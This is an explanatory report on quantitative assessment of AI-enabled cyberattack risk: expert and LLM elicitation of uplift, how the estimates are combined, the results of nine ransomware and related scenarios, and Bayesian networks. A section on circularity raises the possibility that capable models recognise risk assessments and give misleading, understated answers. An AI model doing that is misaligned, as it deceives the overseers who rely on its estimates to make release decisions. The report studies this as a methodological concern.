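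The last three rows contain the answers of only five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. Their discussions may also have widened the difference between the groups. On the fourth task, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%, closer to their colleagues' 60%. However, on the second task, Group A's first estimates were already higher than Group B's, so the discussion of that task cannot have caused the whole disagreement. Five people are too few to show whether cybersecurity experts in general divide into these two camps.

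The team drew a curve through the combined estimates, using a Bayesian method that gives less weight to points where the experts disagreed more. The team concluded that the models available then, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is narrower than the range of the experts' best guesses for the hardest task in the table, which ran from 38% to 75%. Cybench has four tasks harder than that one, which the team left out because they were less relevant to malware.

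Two of the five remaining experts gave a lower probability for the third task than for the second, which conflicts with the curve's assumption that a model that can solve the third task can also solve the second. One of them thought the third task was more tedious than creative, and doubted that a model that could solve it could do other, more useful things. This expert may well have been right about real models.

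Other weaknesses are easier to fix. The experts were unsure how well the target was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task consistently or only once. The later definition of reliable success as more than nine times out of ten resolves the last uncertainty. Some experts also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each task because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

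Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of the same kind would not resolve the main disagreement. They recommended tests that more closely resemble real attacks, such as uplift studies, so that experts have less to infer. Jackson and colleagues later made a similar point about expert elicitation in general. They argued that it partly compensates for the shortcomings of current evaluations, but that relying on it too heavily leaves the uncertainty to subjective judgement.

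### The nine-expert Delphi study

The later study covered a whole risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine made both rounds of estimates at their own pace, with an online workshop in between. This solved the pilot's problem of rushed answers, but the group was still small, and experts willing to give weeks of their time may not be typical of the profession.

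The experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per attack) than about probabilities. Their estimates of these quantities varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, while the spread of their probability estimates stayed roughly the same. The difference may arise partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an expert can imagine twice as many attackers or 20 times as many. The pilot could not have revealed the disagreement about quantities because it covered only a probability.

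Disagreement about quantities strongly affects the final estimate. If one expert expects AI to double the number of attackers and another expects a tenfold increase, their estimates of yearly losses will differ by a factor of five even if they agree on everything else. More precise estimates of attack success would not narrow that gap.

The team also tested whether experts recognised when they should be less certain. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range, so the team calculated, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the widest ranges always accompanied the most unusual guesses, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts followed this pattern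 much more closely than others. A high correlation does not identify the best forecasters, because an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI ability. The team noted this as a departure from the usual pattern, but the expert may have judged the tasks irrelevant to that factor.

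Estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to the factors it informed, or because its five sampled tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. If the sample is the reason, choosing different tasks could have changed how quickly risk appeared to grow with AI ability.

### Language models as estimators

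The nine cyber risk models together need thousands of estimates, far more than the team could get from human experts. Forecasters without specialist knowledge are a possible substitute, but Jackson and colleagues say it is an open question whether such forecasters can estimate something as technical as AI's effect on one step of an attack. Murray and colleagues used human experts to estimate uplift in the ransomware model for smaller firms, and LLM estimators (language models prompted to act as experts) for the other eight risk models.

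The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented profiles. One was an experienced "red team operator", who simulates attacks for large companies and concentrates on what works in practice. The model first analysed the benchmark task and what solving it would imply about an AI system's wider abilities. It then set the lowest and highest plausible values, weighed the arguments, checked whether its answer made sense and gave a final estimate. The published prompt also includes a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past. A second round of estimates made little difference, so the team used only one round. A cybersecurity expert reviewed all the uplift values for implausible results.

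Before using the estimator widely, the team ran four tests:

- It could pick up differences in difficulty between Cybench tasks from their descriptions, when asked to predict how long the fastest human team had taken.
- It generally gave higher uplift for harder tasks.
- Its estimates moved in the expected direction when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended.
- Its estimates and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

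In the last test, the LLM estimator matched the more cautious experts. Like Group B in the pilot, it treated success at capture-the-flag exercises as a limited guide to real attacks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when human experts disagree widely, an estimator has a good chance of producing an estimate close to some of theirs.

A further test took language models with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and compared the uplift the estimator gave from each score. The two estimates for each model should have been about the same, and they were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That is close for a probability of around 60%, but less impressive for small uplifts, such as the five to ten points that the pilot attributed to the models of its time.

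### Where they matched human experts and where they fell short

Both human experts and LLM estimators worked on the ransomware model for smaller firms, so their estimates can be compared directly. Murray and colleagues found that the LLM estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The LLM estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. In the extreme case where the number of attackers, the attempts and the harm were all 70% lower, multiplying them would give less than 3% of the human figure. The LLM estimators' total was well below the human experts' total. If the human experts were closer to the truth, this suggests that the results for the other eight scenarios may also be too low.

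The LLM estimates were also closer to one another than the human experts' estimates were. This could reflect real agreement, but all five LLM profiles used the same model, so their estimates probably relied on many of the same assumptions. Five human experts with different careers would be more likely to overlook different things.

The LLM estimators sometimes gave lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though the prompt stated that the imagined AI could solve both. Human estimates of total risk rose steadily with difficulty. The human experts may have had an advantage because they could see all the tasks together and keep their answers in order. Or the LLM estimators may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than the official ranking did. In either case, the estimators could be consistent between two benchmarks but inconsistent within one.

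Estimates can be perfectly consistent and still be inaccurate. An estimator that always reported half the true uplift would still give higher values for harder tasks and respond correctly to better defences. It would also halve the gap between the estimates from the two benchmarks, making them look more consistent. Comparison with human experts could expose the error only if the experts were right, which nobody has established. Jackson and colleagues accept that the cyber estimates are coherent and plausible in direction, but consider their accuracy unproven.

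A better test would compare the estimates with outcomes the estimator could not have known. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before cybersecurity uplift studies take place and compare them with the results. This would test the estimates of success at particular steps. It would be less useful for estimates of the number of attackers or the harm per attack, where humans and LLMs differ most. This is because a study with recruited volunteers cannot show how many criminals will choose to attack.

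### The circularity objection

A language model used to estimate the danger of language models has much in common with the models it assesses. Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates reflect the model's training data and may carry its biases. More capable models may also recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment, and could give misleading answers. A developer that relied on those answers could release a model partly because that model had understated the danger.

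The cyber study contains a small example of this circularity. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score represented the most capable AI of the time, and the same model estimated how useful such an AI would be to criminals. There is no evidence that it distorted its answers, and the prompts described a hypothetical model, not Claude. But its estimates for quantities were low, as one would expect if it had understated the danger, so the figures alone cannot rule this out.

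Jackson and colleagues reply that these problems do not justify excluding LLM estimators altogether, given how few human experts are available. They call for rigorous validation, a mixture of methods and human oversight. The cyber study began to do all three by testing consistency, comparing its LLM estimators with nine human experts and having a reviewer check the remaining estimates. The reviewer is the weakest safeguard, because one person checking thousands of values for implausible results would probably catch an absurd number but could easily miss a small bias across all of them.

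Using models from several developers would help to detect a bias peculiar to one of them, but not a bias they shared because of similar training data. Human experts could also estimate a random sample of values in every scenario, instead of all the values in one. For now, their time would be best spent estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per attack, since LLM estimators already come close to human experts on probabilities. Even if LLM estimators become as accurate as human experts, regulators may still trust human judgement more. Jackson and colleagues expect that human oversight and greater transparency will be necessary to win regulators' confidence.

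## How are the separate estimates combined, and what did the first cyber models show?

Once experts or LLM estimators have given a value for every step and quantity in a risk model, analysts combine the values, mostly by multiplying them, into an expected yearly loss. Modest changes or errors in several values can therefore compound into a large change or error in the result. Murray and colleagues used this method for their nine cyberattack scenarios and found that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven, but they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

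### Necessary steps and alternative routes

If an attacker has to complete every step, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If there are several routes to the same goal and the attacker can try them all, the attacker fails only if every route fails:

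P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a criminal can get into a network by phishing, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. Adding the percentages would give 50%, which double-counts the cases where both work.

A criminal who has time to try only one route is less likely to succeed. If criminals choose phishing three times out of four, their average chance of success is (0.75 × 30%) + (0.25 × 20%), or 27.5%. Murray and colleagues distinguish all three situations when they divide a stage of an attack into specific methods.

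### How modest changes multiply

In an invented example, ten criminal groups each attempt an attack four times a year. The attack has four necessary steps, and each success costs the victim $20 million. The groups then gain access to an AI model:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | × 1.5 |
| Step 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
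| Step 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Step 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Step 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | × 1.6 |
| Probability that the attack succeeds | 0.05 | 0.1152 | × 2.3 |
| Harm per success | $20 million | $20 million | none |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $166 million | × 4.1 |

None of the inputs rises by more than 60%, but the expected loss more than quadruples. Murray and colleagues call the change in the probability of success "efficacy uplift" and the change in the total number of attempts "volume uplift". Here they are 2.3 and 1.8. The harm per success stays the same, so multiplying the two gives the change in expected loss.

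Safety cases that attach probabilities to their claims have a similar problem, because the probabilities are multiplied together. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 90% certain. Murray and colleagues accept that their own method partly shares this problem.

### From experts' ranges to a spread of losses

The team's software turns each expert's best guess, range and stated confidence into a curve showing how likely the expert considers each value. For probabilities it uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that always lie between zero and one. For quantities such as the number of attackers it uses a PERT distribution, which is a Beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at the most likely value *m*. The average is then:

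mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

The software fits *a* and *b* to the expert's range and confidence. With a minimum of three attempts a year, a most likely value of six and a maximum of 15, the mean would be seven. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the curve extends further above six than below it.

The team asks experts for the most likely value because research on elicitation suggests that people tend to give this value anyway, and give it more accurately than an average. But multiplying the most likely values of several factors generally gives neither the mean nor the most likely value of the total. The team therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation to find the spread of possible results. In each round, the program picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get a possible yearly loss. The ransomware results below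 come from 100,000 rounds.

The program uses one expert per round because an expert's estimates for different factors tend to be correlated. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of three factors and another thinks it will change none of them. Drawing from one expert at a time produces an eightfold increase in half the rounds and no increase in the other half. Mixing their answers would produce an eightfold increase in only one round in eight. Three quarters of the rounds would produce twofold or fourfold increases, which neither expert expects, and the average multiplier would fall from 4.5 to about 3.4.

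This does not account for links between one expert's uncertainties about different factors. An expert who doubts whether criminals can use AI effectively may be wrong about many factors in the same direction. The program draws each factor separately, so it produces such combinations too rarely and may make the spread too narrow.

The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss and leaves out variation from year to year. In the invented baseline, 40 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, produce an average of two successes. If analysts knew every input exactly, the simulation would give $40 million in every round, but actual losses would still vary from year to year. If attempts succeed or fail independently, about 13% of years would have no successes, and about 5% would have five or more, costing at least $100 million.

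This difference matters when a risk threshold limits the chance of yearly damage above a given sum. If 5% of the simulated results exceed $100 million, then according to the experts' estimates, there is a 5% chance that the average yearly loss exceeds that amount. The chance of losing more than $100 million in a particular year could be much higher or lower. To estimate that chance, analysts would also have to simulate the number of successful attacks in a year and the damage from each one.

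### Why independence matters

Suppose an attack has two steps that each succeed half the time. If the steps are independent, an attacker completes both 25% of the time. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. Each step still succeeds 50% of the time on average, but the chance of completing both is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2, or 41%, because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled and therefore likely to complete the second.

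Murray and colleagues try to account for this by asking for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. In this example, the correct answer for the second step is 82%, which gives the right total of 41% (0.5 × 0.82). However, experts have to make this adjustment in their heads, and it grows as the attack continues. For a third step of the same kind, the correct answer would be 89%, because almost all the remaining attackers would be skilled. An expert who gave the ordinary average of 50% each time would greatly underestimate the attack's chance of success.

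The four main risk factors can also depend on one another, but the models have no similar correction for this. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an article about the project by SaferAI's researchers, describes treating the factors as independent as a limiting assumption. For example, the groups that attack most often may also be the most skilled. Suppose five of the ten groups in the invented baseline each make seven attempts a year with a 9% chance of success per attempt, while the other five each make one attempt with a 1% chance. The averages across groups are still four attempts and a 5% chance, but the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 3.2 a year, and the expected loss rises from $40 million to $64 million.

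The researchers considered copulas, mathematical functions that link several distributions while leaving each one unchanged. Copulas would have required experts to estimate the strength of every link, and the researchers doubted that badly estimated links would improve the model.

A critic in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised the larger problem that attackers and defenders respond to each other. If AI makes an attack very profitable, many more criminals may try it. Companies that lose a lot of money will then improve their defences, and criminals will run out of easy targets. Governments may also intervene. The critic thought experts would take better account of these responses if analysts asked them directly how much yearly damage to expect.

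SaferAI's researchers defended narrow questions partly because people asked for a total might each imagine a different scenario. They conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking for them separately. The critic also pointed out that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the answers. A model that combines them in only one way doesn't show this disagreement. Asking each expert for a total as well would reveal it with little extra effort, and SaferAI hopes to do this in future.

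### Missing routes and extreme losses

In the network example, a third way in that worked 10% of the time would raise the chance of getting in from 44% to about 50%, so a model that left it out would underestimate that chance. Leaving out whole scenarios similarly lowers an estimate of total risk. None of the nine models covers worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which damaged data around the world in 2017. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* develops a separate risk model for such worms.

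The nine totals therefore can't be added to give the total risk from cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate. For stolen login details, for example, they counted only the damage from other criminals using the details for ransomware. The models also assume that defences don't change as AI improves, which could make the estimates too high. The team justified this assumption by saying they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

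Rare, very large losses are another problem. When they account for much of the total, the distribution has a fat tail. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reports that cyber losses are fat-tailed and can accumulate because they depend on one another. The BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, notes that complex attacks can affect several organisations at once.

In the invented baseline, suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $10 million and 1% cost $1 billion. The average is still about $20 million, but half of it comes from the billion-dollar attacks. With two successes a year, a billion-dollar attack would happen about once every 50 years, and there is about a two in three chance that a 20-year record would contain none. An expert who relied on a record without one would estimate the harm per success at $10 million, which would halve the estimate of expected loss.

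Unusually large values strongly affect the team's estimate of ransom payments. In a survey by the security company Sophos, the mean ransom demanded from firms with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million was $1.7 million, while the median was $330,000. A later Sophos report put the average payment by such firms at $106,000. The team appears to have treated this figure as a median and multiplied it by the earlier survey's ratio of mean to median, which gave a mean of $550,000. If $106,000 was already a mean, the team's figure is about five times too high.

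Murray and colleagues think the damage per attack is especially likely to have a fat tail. But they ask experts about the average damage, and acknowledge that people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events. The PERT distribution also has a fixed maximum, which rules out absurd values but could also exclude a possible catastrophe. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

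### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the state of the art, based on the best benchmark results they had in October 2025, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and OpenAI's o3 model, running in its Codex tool, on BountyBench. The second was saturation, which represented an AI that could reliably solve the tasks on both benchmarks. In both cases they assumed every attacker had full access to the AI's abilities.

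The team had to simplify the BountyBench result to fit its ranking of 47 tasks by difficulty. The OpenAI agent had solved only tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved two of those and three much harder ones. The agent's score allowed it three tries at each task, which overstated its reliability. But results for newer models were missing, so the team thought its estimates for the state of the art were probably too low.

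With state-of-the-art AI, expected losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for invoice fraud by amateurs. According to the LLM estimators, existing AI could help these attackers write personalised emails and collect information about their victims. Saturated AI increased losses further. The size of the increase had no clear relationship to the attackers' skill.

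For sabotage of a large infrastructure facility, the LLM estimators predicted that the AI of the time could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to saturate the benchmarks probably could. A small increase in risk from one AI model is therefore weak evidence that the next model will also add little.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms. This is strange because attackers could stop using an AI that made their attacks worse. According to the rationales generated by the LLM estimators, the AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, although highly skilled attackers could mostly avoid this. For ransomware against large firms, the probability of success rose, so the fall in expected losses came from other factors, apparently including smaller ransoms.

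The other cause was that LLM estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, if the baseline has a minimum of 1 group, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the PERT formula gives a mean of 13.5. If an estimator keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 6 and 15, the mean drops to about 10.2, and the expected loss falls by about a quarter.

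This effect also lowered some factors in scenarios where the total rose, so the models' uplift estimates may be too low there too. The comparison would have been fairer if the same LLM estimators had also produced the baseline ranges.

### How large were the increases?

Murray and colleagues chart the increases for all nine scenarios and publish detailed figures for ransomware against smaller firms. The table gives the LLM estimates for that scenario. Each range excludes the lowest and highest 5% of simulated values.

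| Quantity | State of the art: most common value | State of the art: range | Saturated: most common value | Saturated: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 | 4–58 | 18 | 5–64 |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 | 71–588 | 250 | 72–712 |
| Probability of success | 1.6% | 0.4–15% | 4.4% | 1.3–18% |
| Expected loss per year | $103 million | $9 million–$1.7 billion | $196 million | $30 million–$2.9 billion |

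The baseline for this scenario was ten groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which gives $102 million a year. The closeness of this figure to the $103 million in the table does not show that AI had almost no effect, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. The peak of such a distribution can be far below the product of the best guesses.

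The team calculated the baseline by multiplying the most common value of each factor. Doing the same for the values with AI gives about $260 million at the state of the art, roughly two and a half times the baseline, and $590 million at saturation, nearly six times the baseline. These figures are only rough guides, because the most common value across several LLM profiles is not the same as a single best guess. Murray and colleagues instead measure uplift by comparing means. On that measure, the human experts estimated much larger increases than the LLM estimators did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

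The team also checked whether its baseline implied a plausible income for the criminals. Under the baseline, each group of ten collected about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per person before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people the team thought were involved earned a similar amount, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but they cover only ransoms, which account for about a fifth of the estimated damage, and the rest is the cost of recovering from the attacks.

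### Which factors and stages contributed most?

To divide an increase among the risk factors, the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly. For factors that multiply together, and where none of them falls, the calculation is simple:

share of a factor = ln(change in that factor) ÷ ln(change in total loss)

In the invented example, the number of groups accounts for 12.8% of the increase, attempts per group for 28.5%, and the probability of success for 58.7%. The harm per success does not change, so its share is zero. If a factor falls, its share is negative, and the team divides each change by the sum of the absolute values of all the changes.

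No single factor was the main cause of change across all nine models, and one that mattered most in one scenario could have little effect in another, or even reduce the risk. In data theft and extortion, for example, state-of-the-art AI did not raise the probability of success, but it produced one of the largest increases in the number of attacks. A test that measured only whether AI made each attack more effective would have missed that increase.

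Attempts per attacker never accounted for the largest share. The reasons given in the LLM estimates were that more attacks would increase the risk of being caught and that criminals might lack the necessary infrastructure. The finding about attempts is less reliable than the others because LLM estimates of quantities, including the number of attempts, tended to be lower than those of human experts.

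The team also divided the change in the probability of success among the stages of an attack. Five stages had more influence than the rest: getting into the network, running malicious code, gaining greater control, moving to other computers, and causing the final damage. The study's summary leaves out gaining greater control and moving to other computers. The pattern varied between scenarios, and the chance of getting into the network sometimes fell even when the total risk rose.

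*Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that, in the human experts' estimates for ransomware against smaller firms, most of the increase in the probability of success at the state of the art came from gaining greater control of the network. Moving between computers contributed little. At saturation, the increase was spread more evenly across the stages.

AI may help most at a different stage from the one where attackers fail most often. Without AI, the criminals in this scenario found it harder to gain greater control than to move between computers, but state-of-the-art AI reversed that order. Getting into the network was the second-largest obstacle both without AI and with state-of-the-art AI, but it became less important at saturation. A company that chose its defences based on past attacks could therefore strengthen a stage that was about to matter less.

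The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI would help attackers take on larger targets. For ransomware, the numbers of attackers and successful attacks both rose more for smaller firms than for large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities, especially at saturation, but successful attacks rose less. More attackers might therefore try to sabotage large facilities without a matching rise in successful attacks.

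### How uncertain were the results?

In the ransomware table, the upper bound for yearly loss is about 200 times the lower bound at the state of the art. At saturation the ratio falls to about 96, but the gap in dollars is larger than at the state of the art. The absolute gap also grew with AI ability in almost all of the nine models.

The human experts gave relatively more weight to extreme losses as AI became more capable, which is reasonable because they had less evidence about such systems. The LLM estimators did not, and their uncertainty was lowest for state-of-the-art AI. Eight of the nine models rely on LLM estimates of uplift, so the ranges from those models probably understate how much uncertainty grows for future AI.

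The team also tested how much the distribution of losses would change if they knew the true value of one risk factor. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on only one, such as the number of attackers, would help but still leave the total very uncertain.

Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and warn against treating them as forecasts, but think they may be useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. They had not yet checked the models against records of real incidents, and they advise against using the estimates directly for decisions without further validation. Comparisons between scenarios also need caution, because differences in the LLM estimators' ranges could change which scenario appears to have the larger increase. Comparisons between stages of the ransomware attack on smaller firms have better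 support because they come from human experts, though from only nine of them.

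## When do Bayesian networks or order-of-magnitude bands serve better?

The scenario method estimates losses in dollars, but only for the attacks that analysts choose to model, and each risk factor depends on a single benchmark. A Bayesian network can combine several kinds of evidence on one question. It is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those that feed into it. Order-of-magnitude bands require only rough estimates, so assessors can survey many more risks.

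### How a network learns from a test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could lead to heavy losses from cyberattacks. Its Bayesian network has three true-or-false variables: the model materially helps attackers, the model passes a hacking test, and cyber damage exceeds a set limit within a year. Arrows run from the first variable to the other two.

Before the test, experts think there is a 20% chance that the model helps attackers. A model that helps has an 80% chance of a positive test, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance. If the test is positive, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model helps:

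P(helps | positive) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 0.67

Out of 100 such models, 20 would help attackers, and 16 of those would test positive. Of the 80 that would not help, 8 would also test positive. Two thirds of the 24 positive results would therefore come from models that help attackers.

If the chance of exceeding the damage limit is 30% with the model's help and 5% without it, the network can also update the risk:

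| Evidence | Chance that the model helps | Chance of exceeding the damage limit |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | 10% |
| Positive test | 67% | 22% |
| Negative test | 5% | 6% |

The calculation can also run from outcome to cause. If damage exceeded the limit and nobody had tested the model, the chance that the model had helped would rise from 20% to 60%.

The network has no arrow between the test and the damage, which represents an assumption that the test matters only as evidence of whether the model helps. A second positive test with the same error rates would raise the 67% to 94% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but it would add almost nothing if both tests used the same exercises. An analyst can show this overlap by linking the tests in the network, whereas someone weighing the results informally might count the same evidence twice.

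The answer also depends on the prior, the probability before the test. If the prior were 5% instead of 20%, the chance that the model helps would be only 30% after a positive test, and the chance of exceeding the damage limit would be about 12%. If the risk threshold were 15%, the model would pass with the lower prior and fail with the higher one. A company that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to choose a low prior.

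### The Berkeley proposal

In January 2026, Krystal Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which recommends using Bayesian networks to make verbal thresholds measurable. Its sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods so much that they outpace defences, or that causes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape".

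To turn this into a network, analysts split the statement into smaller and smaller parts until they reach variables they can measure. They give each variable a short list of possible states and draw arrows to show which variables influence others. They then estimate the probabilities from model tests, incident records and expert judgement. The final variable might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", so the network would give the probability that the risk is intolerable.

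The Berkeley team suggests treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30% and the analysts count this as 20 cases, six of them successes. If ten real attacks then produce five successes, the combined estimate is 11 out of 30, or 37%. With a weight of 200 cases, the estimate would be only 31%. Overconfident experts could therefore keep an estimate close to its starting point long after events began to contradict it.

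The original threshold remains vague even with a Bayesian network, because someone still has to decide whether a "dramatic" shift means twice as many successful attacks or ten times as many. The team acknowledges that its sample threshold shares some of the weaknesses it criticises in companies' thresholds, and says its contribution is the method.

### The phishing case study

The Berkeley team illustrates the method with phishing. It takes from earlier research three ways AI can help: writing realistic messages, choosing and researching victims, and automating the attack. It adds attack volume as another variable and lists evidence that could inform each one. To assess automation, for example, analysts could test a model's ability to carry out multi-step plans and check the price of malicious AI tools on black markets.

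The network also includes defences, which can change the result so much that an estimate without them could be misleading. The white paper cites an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which people clicked on links in 54% of automated, personalised phishing messages, about the same rate as for messages by human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If a company's filter worked that well and the messages it missed were no more convincing than the rest, about 1.5% of the AI messages sent would get a click (54% × 2.75%). Real attackers would probably adjust their messages to get past the filter, so the true figure could be much higher.

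The team did not make this calculation or use its evidence to estimate the probability of crossing the threshold. It calls its networks illustrative or "toy" models and reports that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. Some of the evidence would also be hard to use. For example, an industry group recorded about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but those totals do not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

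The example also ends at whether an employee opens a malicious email, and most of the damage depends on what happens afterwards. To reach the sample threshold, analysts would have to add variables for the rest of the attack, the victim's recovery and every other type of attack that the threshold covers. The case study shows how to choose and link variables, but it does not test whether a completed network would be accurate.

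### Why networks become hard to fill in

Each variable in a network has a conditional probability table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of its parents, the variables that feed directly into it. In the invented example, the table for damage needs only two probabilities, 30% and 5%. If the analysts added a second parent, whether companies keep offline backups, the table would need four. A yes/no variable with ten yes/no parents needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In the ransomware study, by comparison, each expert made 50 estimates per round.

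Analysts can reduce the number of probabilities by grouping variables. If five of the ten parents describe the attackers and five describe the defences, each group can feed into one yes/no summary variable, and the two summaries can feed into the result. The three tables then need 32, 32 and 4 probabilities, or 68 in total. However, this assumes that the details affect the result only through the summaries. If one kind of attack defeats one particular defence, the smaller network might not capture that effect.

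Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their later workshop paper. They therefore cannot directly represent a cycle in which better phishing leads companies to improve their filters, which leads criminals to change their messages. An analyst can get around this by giving each variable a separate copy for each month, so that January's attacks affect February's filters, which affect March's attacks. However, this makes the network much larger, and experts have to estimate how quickly each side responds.

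### Surveying a system aspect by aspect

A Bayesian network is useful only once someone has identified the danger it should describe. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) focus on identifying dangers. They cover a broader range of risks in less detail because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

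Their survey covers four categories of what they call aspects:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as biology or human psychology.
- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as access to other software.
- Impact domains are where harm occurs, whether to individuals, society or the natural world.

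Each category divides into narrower groups and eventually into individual hazards. The method supplies examples, and assessors add other hazards that fit the system they are studying.

In a bottleneck analysis, the assessors imagine each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask which new harms become possible. For example, a model that already plans well might become much more dangerous if it could also make payments. The assessors also consider harm from competence and incompetence. A model could help a criminal write a convincing email, or it could delete a hospital's records by mistake. The nine cyber models would not cover the second case because they all begin with a human attacker.

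The assessors then trace a pathway from the system to the harm. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the project's website, divides a pathway into six elements. An invented phishing example might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | Knowledge of human psychology |
| Hazard close to the source | Personalised deceptive messages |
| Intermediate steps | Staff reveal passwords, and criminals enter a hospital's network |
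| Propagation operator, which describes how the risk spreads or grows | Criminals use each stolen account to deceive more staff |
| Hazard close to the harm | The hospital cannot work without its computers |
| Terminal aspect | Patients' health |

Assessors can work forwards from the model or backwards from the harm. Working backwards could reveal, for example, that a hospital has no paper records, which would not appear in any test of the model.

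### From pathways to a report card

Assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each scenario, which together determine its risk level. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. According to Murray and colleagues, the method suggests estimating likelihood with this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If these probabilities were 90%, 10% and 1%, the result would be 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. The formula is much simpler than a chain of attack steps, but it is written for misuse. To apply it to the accidentally deleted hospital records, an assessor would have to replace the middle term with the probability of a serious mistake.

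The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, which draws attention to the worst scenario but can hide the total risk. Ten independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a 5% chance of happening in a year, would receive the same mark as one such scenario, although the chance that at least one of them happens is 40%. According to the project's website, assessors should read the card together with a count of scenarios at each risk level and the written reasons for each estimate. These would reveal the difference, but a regulator who saw only the card would miss it.

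### What bands gain and lose

Order-of-magnitude bands let assessors avoid claiming more precision than they have. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one of them has a star. You might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, so the chance could be anywhere from one sixth to four sixths. Giving that range shows how little you know about the die, which a single figure would hide. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk, and that probabilities are therefore not always the best way to express it.

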